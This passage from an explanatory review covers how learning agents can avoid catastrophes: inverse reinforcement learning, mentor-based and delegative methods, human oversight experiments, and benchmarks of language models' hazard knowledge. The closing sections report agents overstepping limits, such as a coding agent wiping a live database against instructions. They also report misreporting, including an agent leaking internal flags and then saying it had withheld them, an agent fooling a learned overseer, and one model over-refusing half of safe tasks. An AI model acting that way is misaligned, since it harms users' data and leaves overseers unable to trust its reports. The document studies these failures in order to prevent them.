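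The proof's main assumption is that the demonstrator always does the best that the prohibitions allow. This requires the demonstrator to know about every danger already, so the assumption can fail when a danger is new. Australian crocodiles that had never encountered cane toads ate toad as readily as chicken, so an algorithm that learned from them would have marked toads as permitted. With lever C, the algorithm would be too cautious, as SafeOpt is. If it were given the information that C had a high reward, it would forbid C merely because nobody in the old recordings had pulled it.

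### Reading the state of the world

An agent may be able to learn what people avoid without seeing them act. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed this in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). Suppose a robot has to cross a living room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Nobody has told the robot to spare the vase. But people have lived in the room for a year and the vase is still intact, so they must have been walking around it.

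Their algorithm simulates how the residents would have behaved in the past under different possible preferences, and gives more weight to the preferences that make the present state likely. Suppose the robot finds a vase intact, having started with even odds on whether the residents care about it. If they care, the vase had a 95% chance of surviving the year, and if they don't, a 10% chance. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of about 90% that they care.

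If the vase stands on a high shelf, it would probably have survived whether or not people cared about it. If its chance of survival was 99% with care and 95% without, the robot's estimate that people care about it rises only from 50% to 51%. An intact object is evidence of care only if people had the opportunity to break it, which limits what the method can reveal about new dangers. A pocket of gas under a town looks the same whether people have avoided drilling into it or don't know it is there.

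### Why avoidance is ambiguous

A person who weighs risks avoids an action if the probability of harm times the size of the harm exceeds the gain. Suppose a worker refuses a shortcut that would save time worth 0.8. The worker may believe that it carries a 1% chance of losing 100, or a 50% chance of losing 2. The expected loss is 1 in both cases, so the worker would refuse with either belief. Raising the gain doesn't show which belief the worker holds, because the worker takes the shortcut in both cases once the gain exceeds 1.

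The two beliefs call for very different responses to evidence. Suppose ten other people take the shortcut and are unharmed. If the risk were 50% each time, this would happen only about once in 1,000 tries, so the worker should conclude that the shortcut is much safer than it seemed. If the risk is 1%, it would happen about 90% of the time, and the worker should still stay away. An agent that has learned only that people avoid the shortcut can't determine which response is right.

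The lever example has the same ambiguity. If a trap gives a reward of −*L* each round, we can infer only that a person who refuses lever B has a *p* above 0.4/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 0.4 if they think of ruin as earning nothing (*L* = 0), and 0.004 if they put *L* at 99.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a poker example in which the same action fits opposite goals. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and she calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair.

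People may also avoid an action because it is pointless rather than harmful, such as walking to work backwards. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm excludes such actions by considering only those that would have earned more reward, but this works only if it knows the rewards. With real people, it usually has to learn the rewards too. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. It estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers trade off traffic, distance, hills, scenery and safety, so a road they avoid may be dangerous or just slow.

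More recordings of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that even complete knowledge of an expert's behaviour in one environment leaves the reward uncertain by a term that depends on the state. For example, an agent behaves the same with or without a bonus for entering a room if it loses the same amount, adjusted upward for discounting, when it leaves. Watching people in several environments helps, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but a wrong model of how they choose can still cause large errors in the inferred reward.

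### Values and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without any such model. They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, meaning everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help when simplicity is measured by program length, as in the universal prior. The table gives four explanations for why a person stays away from cliff edges.

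| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Not to fall, among many other things | Fairly sensibly, with human biases |
| Nothing | Does exactly what we observe, whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what we observe | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To fall, and the reverse of everything else in the first row | Always does what would be sensible for someone with the opposite wants |

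The explanations in the second and third rows are about as short as possible, because a program that reproduces the behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to become either of them. The explanation in the last row is the one in the first row with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly as long. An agent that preferred short explanations would therefore have no good reason to choose "wants not to fall" over "wants to fall". If it chose wrongly, it might try to help people fall off cliffs.

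The result holds for any "reasonable" programming language. As with the universal prior, someone could design a language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These can't come from the observations alone.

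Critics reply that the argument would also rule out physics. A physicist could explain every event in history with a law that lists the events, yet the preference for simplicity seems to serve physics well. They add that Armstrong and Mindermann show the sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so the sensible explanation might be the shortest. This is a fair criticism of that step, which the paper presents as a conjecture.

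Defenders answer that physicists mainly need to predict events, and that separating wants from mistakes in behaviour is an additional task. The sensible explanation has to specify, for example, that paying more for chocolate after seeing an irrelevant high number is a mistake, but paying more for better chocolate isn't. They concede that a couple of extra bits would rule out the absurd explanations in the table, but say that slightly less absurd ones would take their place. The criticism also doesn't address the reversed explanation in the last row, which is the most worrying one for an agent that has to avoid catastrophes.

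A more practical response is to accept the theorem and add information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes recording people's behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known, and training a model on these examples to infer rewards from behaviour. For instance, if we know that a person wants to win a poker game, we can see what their mistakes look like. Somebody still has to supply the known rewards, and there are few recorded examples involving catastrophes to learn from.

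### Outside the demonstrated states

An agent can sidestep the theorem by copying what people do without trying to explain it. If people never approach the cliff edge, the agent won't either. The difficulty comes when the agent reaches a state that no demonstrator visited.

In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to copy expert behaviour from recordings, including 25 demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door. For each state, a network predicted the expert's average action and the *variance* around it, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. The variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero in unfamiliar states, where it should have grown, so the network was most certain where it had no data.

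The cause is the training method, which rewards the network only for fitting the demonstrations. Nothing in the data penalises false confidence elsewhere. This matters because developers often use a copy as a starting point for further learning. The agent then maximises its reward minus a penalty for deviating from the copy, and for a single action the main part of the penalty is

(agent's action − copy's predicted action)² ÷ (2 × variance)

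If the two actions differ by 0.5 and the variance is 0.01, this comes to 12.5. If the variance falls to 0.0001, it comes to 1,250. The penalty for departing from the copy is therefore largest where the copy's actions are only guesses. Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem, and neither did combining several networks.

Rudner and colleagues had more success with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. On the door task, they compared agents that started with the same predicted actions but different uncertainty estimates. Agents with the usual neural-network estimates succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse, while those with the Gaussian process succeeded nearly every time.

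The better estimate helps the agent learn but doesn't keep it safe. Where the variance is large, the penalty is small, so the agent is free to explore, which is useful when it can simply start again after a failure. But in a world with traps, demonstrators never visited some places because they were avoiding them. The variance doesn't show which places are dangerous, because it measures only uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do there.

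More demonstrations can fill some of the gaps. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about what is forbidden. Unlike an advisor consulted during operation, the demonstrator has to anticipate the relevant situations.

### A human sense of similarity

A Gaussian process also needs a rule for how similar two states are, because that determines which states count as far from the data. The designer normally chooses this rule. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether agents learn more safely if their similarity judgments match people's. Their motivating example is a robot that steals candy and gets a mild penalty. It should learn to stop stealing candy and to avoid similar,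 more harmful actions it hasn't tried.

The agents in the experiment learned from ratings instead of demonstrations. People rated the morality of 50 briefly described actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, from 0 to 100. They also judged how similar pairs of actions were. Wynn and colleagues then obtained similarity judgments for the same pairs from 20 language models and used each set to build an agent. Each agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and saw a noisy version of the human rating after each choice. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

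The more closely an agent's similarity judgments matched the human ones, the better its choices were and the fewer actions it took with a rating below 50, both during learning and on the unseen actions. The pattern also held for most of the ten human values that Wynn and colleagues tested, including fairness and honesty. The exception was judging how difficult an action is, where human-like similarity judgments gave no significant advantage on unseen actions. In simulations, an agent whose similarity judgments were too far from the human ones did worse than an agent that ignored similarity.

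The evidence is limited to 50 actions and to ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the agents lost only points for harmful choices. Still, it suggests how a mild penalty could warn an agent about a catastrophe it has never encountered, much like the lamp in the lever example. The warning extends only to things that people see as similar. Someone who had never heard of cane toads might well group them with harmless frogs, and a robot with the same sense of similarity would too.

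## Human advice: an agent that asks before acting

Demonstrators have to anticipate what an agent will need to know. An agent that can ask for advice while it works can instead wait until it reaches a situation to find out what a person would do there. The person or system it asks is its *advisor*, or *mentor* in some papers.

Asking first matters most when the agent can't undo its actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives examples for agents built on language models, which act through other software, such as deleting a record, submitting a form, sending a message or completing a payment. A chatbot's mistake is usually just a wrong statement, but an agent with tools may make a change that nobody can reverse.

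In the two-lever example, advice can replace knowledge of traps. Suppose an agent can watch an advisor who knows the levers, never enters a trap and, if B is safe, pulls it one time in ten. If the advisor pulls B, the agent knows that B is safe. If the advisor pulls A 30 times in a row, B is probably a trap, because the chance of such a run is only 4% when B is safe. This raises the agent's *p* from 0.5 to 0.96 without anyone entering the trap.

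The agent did not need to know beforehand which lever was dangerous, but it did need to believe that its advisor avoids traps. Asking for advice therefore replaces a prior about the environment with a prior about the advisor, which is often easier to justify.

### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

The 2025 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues starts with no beliefs about how the environment works. It knows a set of possible policies, one of which is the mentor's, and it can measure the distance between two states. Suppose an agent has to decide whether a spot on an X-ray needs further tests. The state is the size of the spot, and the agent treats sizes within 0.2 mm of each other as similar. At each step, it does the following:

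1. An ordinary learning algorithm, of the kind that works well when no mistake is fatal, proposes an action, such as sending the patient home.
2. The agent looks through the states it has saved from earlier questions and finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is above the threshold, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and saves the state and the answer. With a 3.1 mm spot, it asks if the nearest spot that the doctor dismissed measured 2.5 mm.
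4. If the distance is below the threshold, the agent takes the proposed action. With a 3.1 mm spot, it does this if the doctor has dismissed one of 3 mm.
5. Occasionally, at random, the agent asks about a state whether or not it is familiar, and gives less weight to the policies that disagree with the answer.

Step 2 ignores states where the mentor took a different action. If the doctor ordered tests for a 3.1 mm spot, that is no reason to think sending the next such patient home is safe.

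The learning algorithm limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the threshold limits how much harm each disagreement can do. The second limit depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*: what the mentor does in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. More precisely, using the answer from a state at distance *d* adds at most *L* × *d* to the risk of catastrophe, for some fixed number *L*. The total added risk is then at most

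*L* × threshold × number of disagreements

For longer tasks, the algorithm uses a smaller threshold, and the total approaches zero.

An agent that avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor also earns almost as much reward. When the agent acts differently from the mentor, it can lose reward immediately, or reach a worse state and lose reward at every later step. In a task of *T* steps, the expected loss is therefore at most about *T* times the total added risk. The added risk approaches zero as tasks get longer, so the average loss per step does too. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also approaches zero.

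Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that went to Hell while its mentor went to Heaven would lose reward at every step after the first. But an agent that matches a reckless mentor is reckless too.

Besides local generalisation, the guarantee requires that:

- the mentor follows a fixed policy from the set the agent knows
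- the set is limited enough for an ordinary learner to find a good policy from a modest number of answers
- the agent sees the complete state and measures distances perfectly
- for some sets of policies, the environment doesn't keep sending the agent to a few hand-picked states.

The agent doesn't need to observe any rewards, and the mentor doesn't have to act optimally.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that without some limit on the set of policies, an agent that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible states into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in any other.

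Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps and there are 30,000 sections. It has to guess in at least 29,000 of them, so it takes the wrong action about 480,000 times. If each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 120,000, the agent has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### What the questions cost

For a state described by *n* numbers, the number of questions the 2025 algorithm asks grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The table shows the results for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

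| Numbers that describe a state (*n*) | Threshold distance | Questions | Limit on total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 930,000 | 0.93 |

When one number describes what the agent observes, it asks for advice about 3% of the time. With ten numbers, far fewer than the thousands needed to describe a camera image, it asks more than half the time, and the limit on its risk is too weak to be very reassuring.

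The growth comes from the number of questions needed to cover all the possible states. If each answer holds over a distance of about 0.1, ten questions cover a line of length 1, but a square needs about 100 and a ten-dimensional cube about 10 billion. The 2024 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues needed about 100,000 questions for *n* = 1 and 720,000 for *n* = 10. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it doesn't have to ask questions in every region.

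### An advisor who is merely sane

Kosoy had already published a different approach, *delegative reinforcement learning*, in 2019. Its advisor has to be "sane", which means never entering a trap and always having at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. If every action is safe, even an advisor who picks at random is sane. The agent works as follows:

1. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses and gives them equal weight. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves.
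2. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and adopts the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses still on the list. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action in this state, the agent lets the advisor act instead.
4. It updates the weights and drops any hypothesis whose weight has become very small.

In the lever example, the trap hypothesis implies that the advisor never pulls B, so the agent won't pull B while that hypothesis is on the list. The advisor's first pull of B rules out the hypothesis, and the agent can then pull B in every round. In the safe world, an agent that always left the choice to the advisor would average only 0.64 a round, because the advisor pulls B one time in ten. Kosoy's agent gets close to 1. She can therefore measure it against the best possible policy, whereas Plaut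 and colleagues measure theirs against the mentor.

Kosoy's agent also asks fewer questions. If it plans about a million steps ahead, the bound is about 32 questions, ignoring constants, but the constants are large. With 100 times as many hypotheses, the bounds on questions and regret rise by a factor of at least 1,000. The number of states also has to be finite. Plaut and colleagues object that this lets an agent eventually ask about every state, while in the real world an agent probably never sees exactly the same state twice.

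Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant in which only the advisor knows the reward. The advisor must be a *soft maximiser*, someone who chooses better actions more often than worse ones. A reader objected that a soft maximiser would occasionally enter a trap, and so would an agent that delegated to one. Kosoy replied that the theorem assumes the advisor makes fewer mistakes as the planning horizon grows and more is at stake, so the chance of entering a trap approaches zero.

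The post also considers an advisor who is uncertain about the environment. If the agent correctly believes that the advisor's probabilities are calibrated, it ends up doing about as well as anyone could with those probabilities. The agent can therefore learn what a designer knows without the designer having to write it all down as a prior, but it also takes on the risks the designer would accept. If an advisor thinks there is a 10% chance that B is a trap and wants to maximise expected reward, the agent will learn to pull B.

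### Mentors for agents that consider every environment

Some agents consider every environment that a computer could simulate, so they have neither a short list of hypotheses nor a measure of distance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes one such agent. The agent ranks environments by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight reaches a chosen share of the total, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across these environments.

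If *p* is 0.1 in the lever example, the safe world covers only 90% of the weight, so the agent also has to consider the trap world. In the worst case, B gives no reward and A gives 0.6, so the agent pulls A. It pulls B only if *p* is below 0.05, whereas an agent that maximises expected reward pulls B if *p* is below 0.4.

This pessimism would prevent the agent from learning about B, so it has a mentor. At each step, the agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how much reward that mentor would get there. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking.

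Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result about events that a computer can recognise within certain limits. Designers choose a class of such events, and for any event in the class, they can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will almost certainly never be the first to cause that event. They don't need to describe the event or even think of it, so this is one of the few guarantees that cover novel dangers. But the agent needs an impractical amount of computation.

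Mentee, the mentored agent of Cohen and colleagues, is bolder. It asks when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor, and otherwise maximises expected reward. Because it can learn only a limited amount in total, it asks less and less. They point out that this makes only its exploration safe, and that it could still generalise badly and destroy itself when acting on its own.

Ebtekar and Cohen also add mentors to their agent that imagines large losses. The agent hands control to a mentor at random, less and less often, and also whenever its expected value falls below −1. If the imagined loss *L* is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause an event with a short description. But each extra bit in the description doubles the *L* required, so a danger that takes 100 bits to describe needs an *L* of at least 10^30, ignoring constants. The agent also avoids harmless novelty,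 so it can't achieve anything that requires doing better than its mentors could.

| Agent | What the advisor must do | Benchmark | What the theorem says about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | The best policy | The chance of entering a trap approaches zero as the planning horizon grows |
| Plaut and colleagues | Follow a fixed policy from a known set | The mentor | The total risk added to the mentor's approaches zero as tasks get longer |
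| Cohen and Hutter | Follow a policy that is on the agent's list | The mentor | The agent is very unlikely to be the first to cause an event in the chosen class |
| Cohen and colleagues | Follow a policy that is on the agent's list | The mentor | Exploration is as safe as the mentor, but other actions may not be |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Avoid the event in question | The best of several mentors | The agent is never the first to cause an event with a short description |

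### Tests with overseers and mentors

In *Trial without Error* (2018), the best-known experiment with a person in the loop, William Saunders and colleagues had a human overseer step in without being asked. The overseer watched an agent learn Atari video games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a program on the overseer's decisions to take over the blocking. The agent lost reward for every action that the person or the program blocked.

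The person had to watch for about four hours. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the scheme prevented all of them. When they were more complex, the second program missed some, and the agent found situations that fooled the program. Saunders and colleagues estimated that harder environments would require an unworkable amount of human labour.

Blocking requires the overseer to recognise a dangerous action when the agent is about to take it. An advisor who chooses the action has an easier task. Cohen and colleagues argue that people avoid many complicated dangers because they would never think of the actions that lead there, and might not recognise those actions as dangerous if an agent proposed them. But if overseers can be trusted to recognise danger, Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking to their own method, because it interferes less with the agent.

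Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step, and the same chance of holding a reward dispenser. The mentor was a program that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked its mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also outperformed three agents that explored for themselves, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

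The test was easier than the real world, because Mentee's set of possible mentors included the true one, and that mentor never made a mistake about a trap. The newer algorithms are further from practical use. Plaut and colleagues say theirs isn't ready, and Ebtekar and Cohen say theirs still needs experiments to show whether it can be both safe and useful.

### Similarity is also a prior

The agent's measure of distance between states serves as a prior, although Plaut and colleagues say the agent has no prior knowledge of the environment. If the risk of cancer jumped sharply at 3 mm, an answer about a 3 mm spot would be dangerously wrong for one of 3.1 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply, correctly, that a better description of the state would place the two spots far apart, but whoever chooses that description would need to know about the jump.

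They add that the agent doesn't need to know the description, only how far the present state is from those it has asked about. Knowing that distance is equivalent to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they acknowledge that building one is a major open problem. They also report that without the assumption of local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the set of policies is easy to learn.

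An agent with a poor measure of distance can mistake a new danger for something familiar, and it gives no warning because it doesn't ask. An agent that grouped cane toads with harmless frogs wouldn't ask about its first toad. If a new lever C looked like lever A, an agent that compared levers by appearance would pull C without asking.

The Bayesian agents use their lists of hypotheses in place of a measure of distance. Kosoy's agent asks about an action only if some hypothesis implies that the advisor would avoid it. If the true danger is missing from the list, the agent may act without asking.

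### When the advisor doesn't understand the plan

Even if the agent asks at the right time, the advisor may not know the answer. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy acknowledged that her assumptions were unrealistic for humans. They require an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe, so they don't fit cases where AI is meant to prevent catastrophes that people can't. According to *New paper* (2019), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, she later worked out a variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that its advisor couldn't prevent alone.

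In an online discussion, a critic pointed out that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so after an agent has changed the situation. For example, an agent halfway through building a nuclear reactor might ask an advisor who doesn't understand reactors what to do next. Alone, the advisor might never cause a meltdown, because they would never build a reactor, but their advice could easily cause one here.

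Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. She suggested that the advisor write down their reasoning in a diary as they work. The agent learns to act as the advisor would at their best, so it keeps the diary too, and an advisor who takes over can read what the agent was trying to do. The agent's prior would include the rules for using the diary and the assumption that writing in it has no side effects.

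The critic answered that asking the agent to write out its reactor plan was essentially requiring its reasoning to be transparent, which is itself a hard problem. Kosoy replied that the framework would produce this transparency without a separate technique, because the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either.

This reply gives the agent a reason to write an explanation, but the advisor still has to judge whether the explanation is true and complete. An advisor who knows nothing about reactors may not notice that the plan leaves out the cooling system. Kosoy presented the diary as an idea that still needed formal analysis.

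Software agents can run into a milder form of the problem. *Designing for Doubt* describes an agent that makes an unchecked assumption at its second step and builds every later step on it. If the agent asks for help at the tenth step, the advisor inherits the assumption, perhaps without knowing it. Ebtekar and Cohen raise a similar concern about their own guarantee, which relies on mentors who avoid disasters even when they take over from other policies.

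### One mistake in a billion

In another dispute, the designer of an agent that imitates people asked what would happen in Kosoy's framework if the advisor had a one-in-a-billion chance of entering some trap. Her algorithm allows an action if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it. Even a one-in-a-billion chance qualifies, so the agent might regard the action as safe and take it every time. Kosoy confirmed that the theorem sets no limit in this case, because it assumes that the advisor never takes an unsafe action.

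She added that the result extends easily to an advisor who makes such mistakes, provided they are much rarer than the advisor's best actions. If the advisor takes the best action at least one time in 100 and an unsafe one less than one time in a million, the agent can ignore anything the advisor does extremely rarely. But the designers need to know both rates roughly.

The critic wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on these rates, since there might be countless traps, each with its own unknown probability. Under such a guarantee, an agent's chance of entering any trap would be at most a fixed multiple of its advisor's. Kosoy explained that an imitator aims only to act like the advisor, while her agent aims to do much better, which requires stronger assumptions.

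The disagreement shows that an agent trying to outperform its advisor may take more risk than an imitator would. If an advisor pulls a particular lever once in 10,000 rounds, the pull could be a good idea or a mistake. An imitator also pulls the lever about once in 10,000 rounds, so it takes roughly the same risk as the advisor. An agent trying to do better has to decide whether the pull was a good idea. If it wrongly decides that it was, it will pull the lever at the next opportunity.

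## Pretraining on human data

An advisor must be available when the agent needs one, but people have already written down much of what they know about danger, in accident reports, cookbooks, instruction manuals and court records. A *language model* learns from this material through *pretraining*, in which developers adjust a program to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text from the words before it. Many models learn from images too. Developers can then turn the model into an agent by using its output to control software or a robot.

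### Beliefs that come from prediction

A language model that predicts text well has to give some probability to an electric shock after the words "He reached into the toaster with a metal fork and". Nobody needs to write this down as a rule, because thousands of stories, warnings and news items imply it. The model's probabilities for the continuations act as a prior over which actions are dangerous.

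These probabilities reflect how often people write about an outcome, which can differ from how often it happens. Suppose 100 people pull lever B and 10 of them fall into the trap. If all 10 write about it, but only 10 of the other 90 write about their result, half of the accounts describe the trap. A model that learned from them would put *p* at 0.5 and pull A. If the trap kills its victims and nobody sees it happen, only the other 90 can write, and the model would put *p* at 0.

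Models can also learn to predict the results of an agent's own actions. Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that predict what a computer system will return after a command, a click or a web search. They learned from more than 10 million records of agents using such systems. In one example, a model reads a Python script and predicts that running it will exhaust the computer's memory. An agent with this ability might foresee, before running a command, that it would erase a disk.

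The same training teaches a model how to cause harm. A warning never to mix bleach with ammonia contains the chemistry a poisoner would need, and predicting the next page of a thriller requires working out what a clever murderer would do. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of what people write, whether they are preventing harm or planning it. A pretrained model therefore has no particular tendency to avoid the harms it can describe, and developers have to add one through further training.

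*Inspect Robots* (October 2026) tested whether that further training carries over to robots. Six models each received four unsafe instructions while controlling a pair of robot arms. Four of them (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll.

### Tests of hazard knowledge

Models do well when a question describes a danger in words. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to turn reports from US emergency rooms into 319 short scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model being tested has to choose the most likely injury from four options. In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on this task, where guessing would give 25%.

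Scores were lower on questions about actions. The best models were right 74% of the time about how a proposed action would change the risk, and 66% of the time about how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. They also did worse at recognising risks in videos.

The hardest test gave models a robot's physical limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Since they were told the limits, the test measures how well they can apply a rule to a picture, and they don't need to know the rule beforehand.

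None of these tests has a separate human score. Five people per scenario supplied the correct answers, and Jindal and colleagues removed the scenarios on which the five disagreed too much.

Laboratories are harder for language models than homes, perhaps because fewer people write about laboratory accidents. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. According to the abstract of the later version, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, none of the 19 models scored above 70% on identifying hazards. A journal published the study in January 2026, but the preprint's last update was in June 2025, so the scores are at least that old. The blog post *Contextual Distraction* (2026) highlights another of the study's findings, that letting a model consult reference documents can make its answers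 worse.

*LABSHIELD* (March 2026) tested 32 models and found that multiple-choice tests can overstate their abilities. On average, the models scored 32% lower on more open-ended questions about professional laboratories than on multiple-choice questions about general topics. The drop was largest in interpreting hazards and planning safely around them.

### From naming a danger to avoiding it

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tests separately whether a model can recognise a risk and whether it can decide what to do about it. Models were shown a picture of a scene, given a task for a robot, and asked to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for missing information or proceed with precautions. They also had to explain the risk and propose the next step. The table shows the share of 1,092 tasks on which each of two leading models got everything right up to each stage.

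| Stage | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right kind of response | 72.6% | 70.6% | 94.0% |
| Also identified the risk | 69.6% | 67.7% | Not measured |
| Also proposed an adequate next step | 56.1% | 55.8% | Not measured |

The human figure is based on the majority vote of three experts on a sample of the tasks, and it covers only the choice of response. When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response, it also identified the risk 96% of the time. But in about a fifth of the cases where it got both right, its next step was inadequate.

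Cui and colleagues also tested models on sequences of images showing a task in progress. When a sequence called for precautions and GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and named the right risk, it still failed at the final stage 27.1% of the time.

Most of the leading models' mistakes were overly cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful request, but it held back on 49.2% of the safe single-picture tasks. This resembles the agent that overstates *p* and always pulls lever A. The scenes came from a video generator because staging such hazards would be dangerous, and they may differ from what a robot's cameras would see.

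Models that control a robot directly can make mistakes that are obvious when described in words. In November 2026, *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues) tested six leading models on 92 tasks with a simulated robot arm and 13 with a physical one. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The models' harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, counting potential harm such as moving a knife over someone's hand. Ordinary robot safety rules don't prevent these mistakes, because a robot can avoid every collision and still drop a phone into water.

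Zhu and colleagues then added a second model to check the instruction, each action and each irreversible operation, such as opening the gripper. It scored how safe each one looked in the current camera images and blocked any with a low score. Harm fell for all six models, and four of them caused none on the physical robot. This suggests that models can often recognise these dangers when asked directly. But they also gave both models a written safety policy, so some of the improvement may have come from rules that people wrote.

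Developers don't yet rely on this knowledge where lives are at stake. In July 2026, Parada announced a new robotics model in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) and called it Google's safest so far. The accompanying documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transportation.

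### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, though he later did. When he questioned the agent, it called its action a catastrophic failure, so it could recognise the damage afterwards. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, which protects the live data whatever the agent believes.

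In the same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Each move then renamed a file to the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous file, so only the last one remained.

*Designing for Doubt* calls this kind of problem a *verification gap*, where the agent can't tell whether one action worked before it takes the next. It recommends a single limited check, such as listing the folder's contents, and handing the task to a person if the result is still unclear.

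It traces part of the problem to the way developers score agents. In one widely used test, an agent that correctly guesses which database record to change scores the same as one that checked. Another common scoring method gives zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. An agent trained to do well on such tests has little reason to pause.

The measured failure rates are high. *Designing for Doubt* reports that in a 2024 test with 144 cases, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. The paper's own preliminary evaluation, from June 2026, used 144 scenarios and models from seven families. A program that checked each action before it ran blocked 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous ones, and the agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where they had authorisation to act.

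An agent may also state a rule and then break it. TinyFish's *it did the job perfectly and leaked anyway* discusses a test that two government safety institutes ran on three agents. In one run, a model noted that a customer must not see the company's internal risk flags, sent them to the customer anyway, and then reported that it had withheld them.

### Measuring the gap between belief and action

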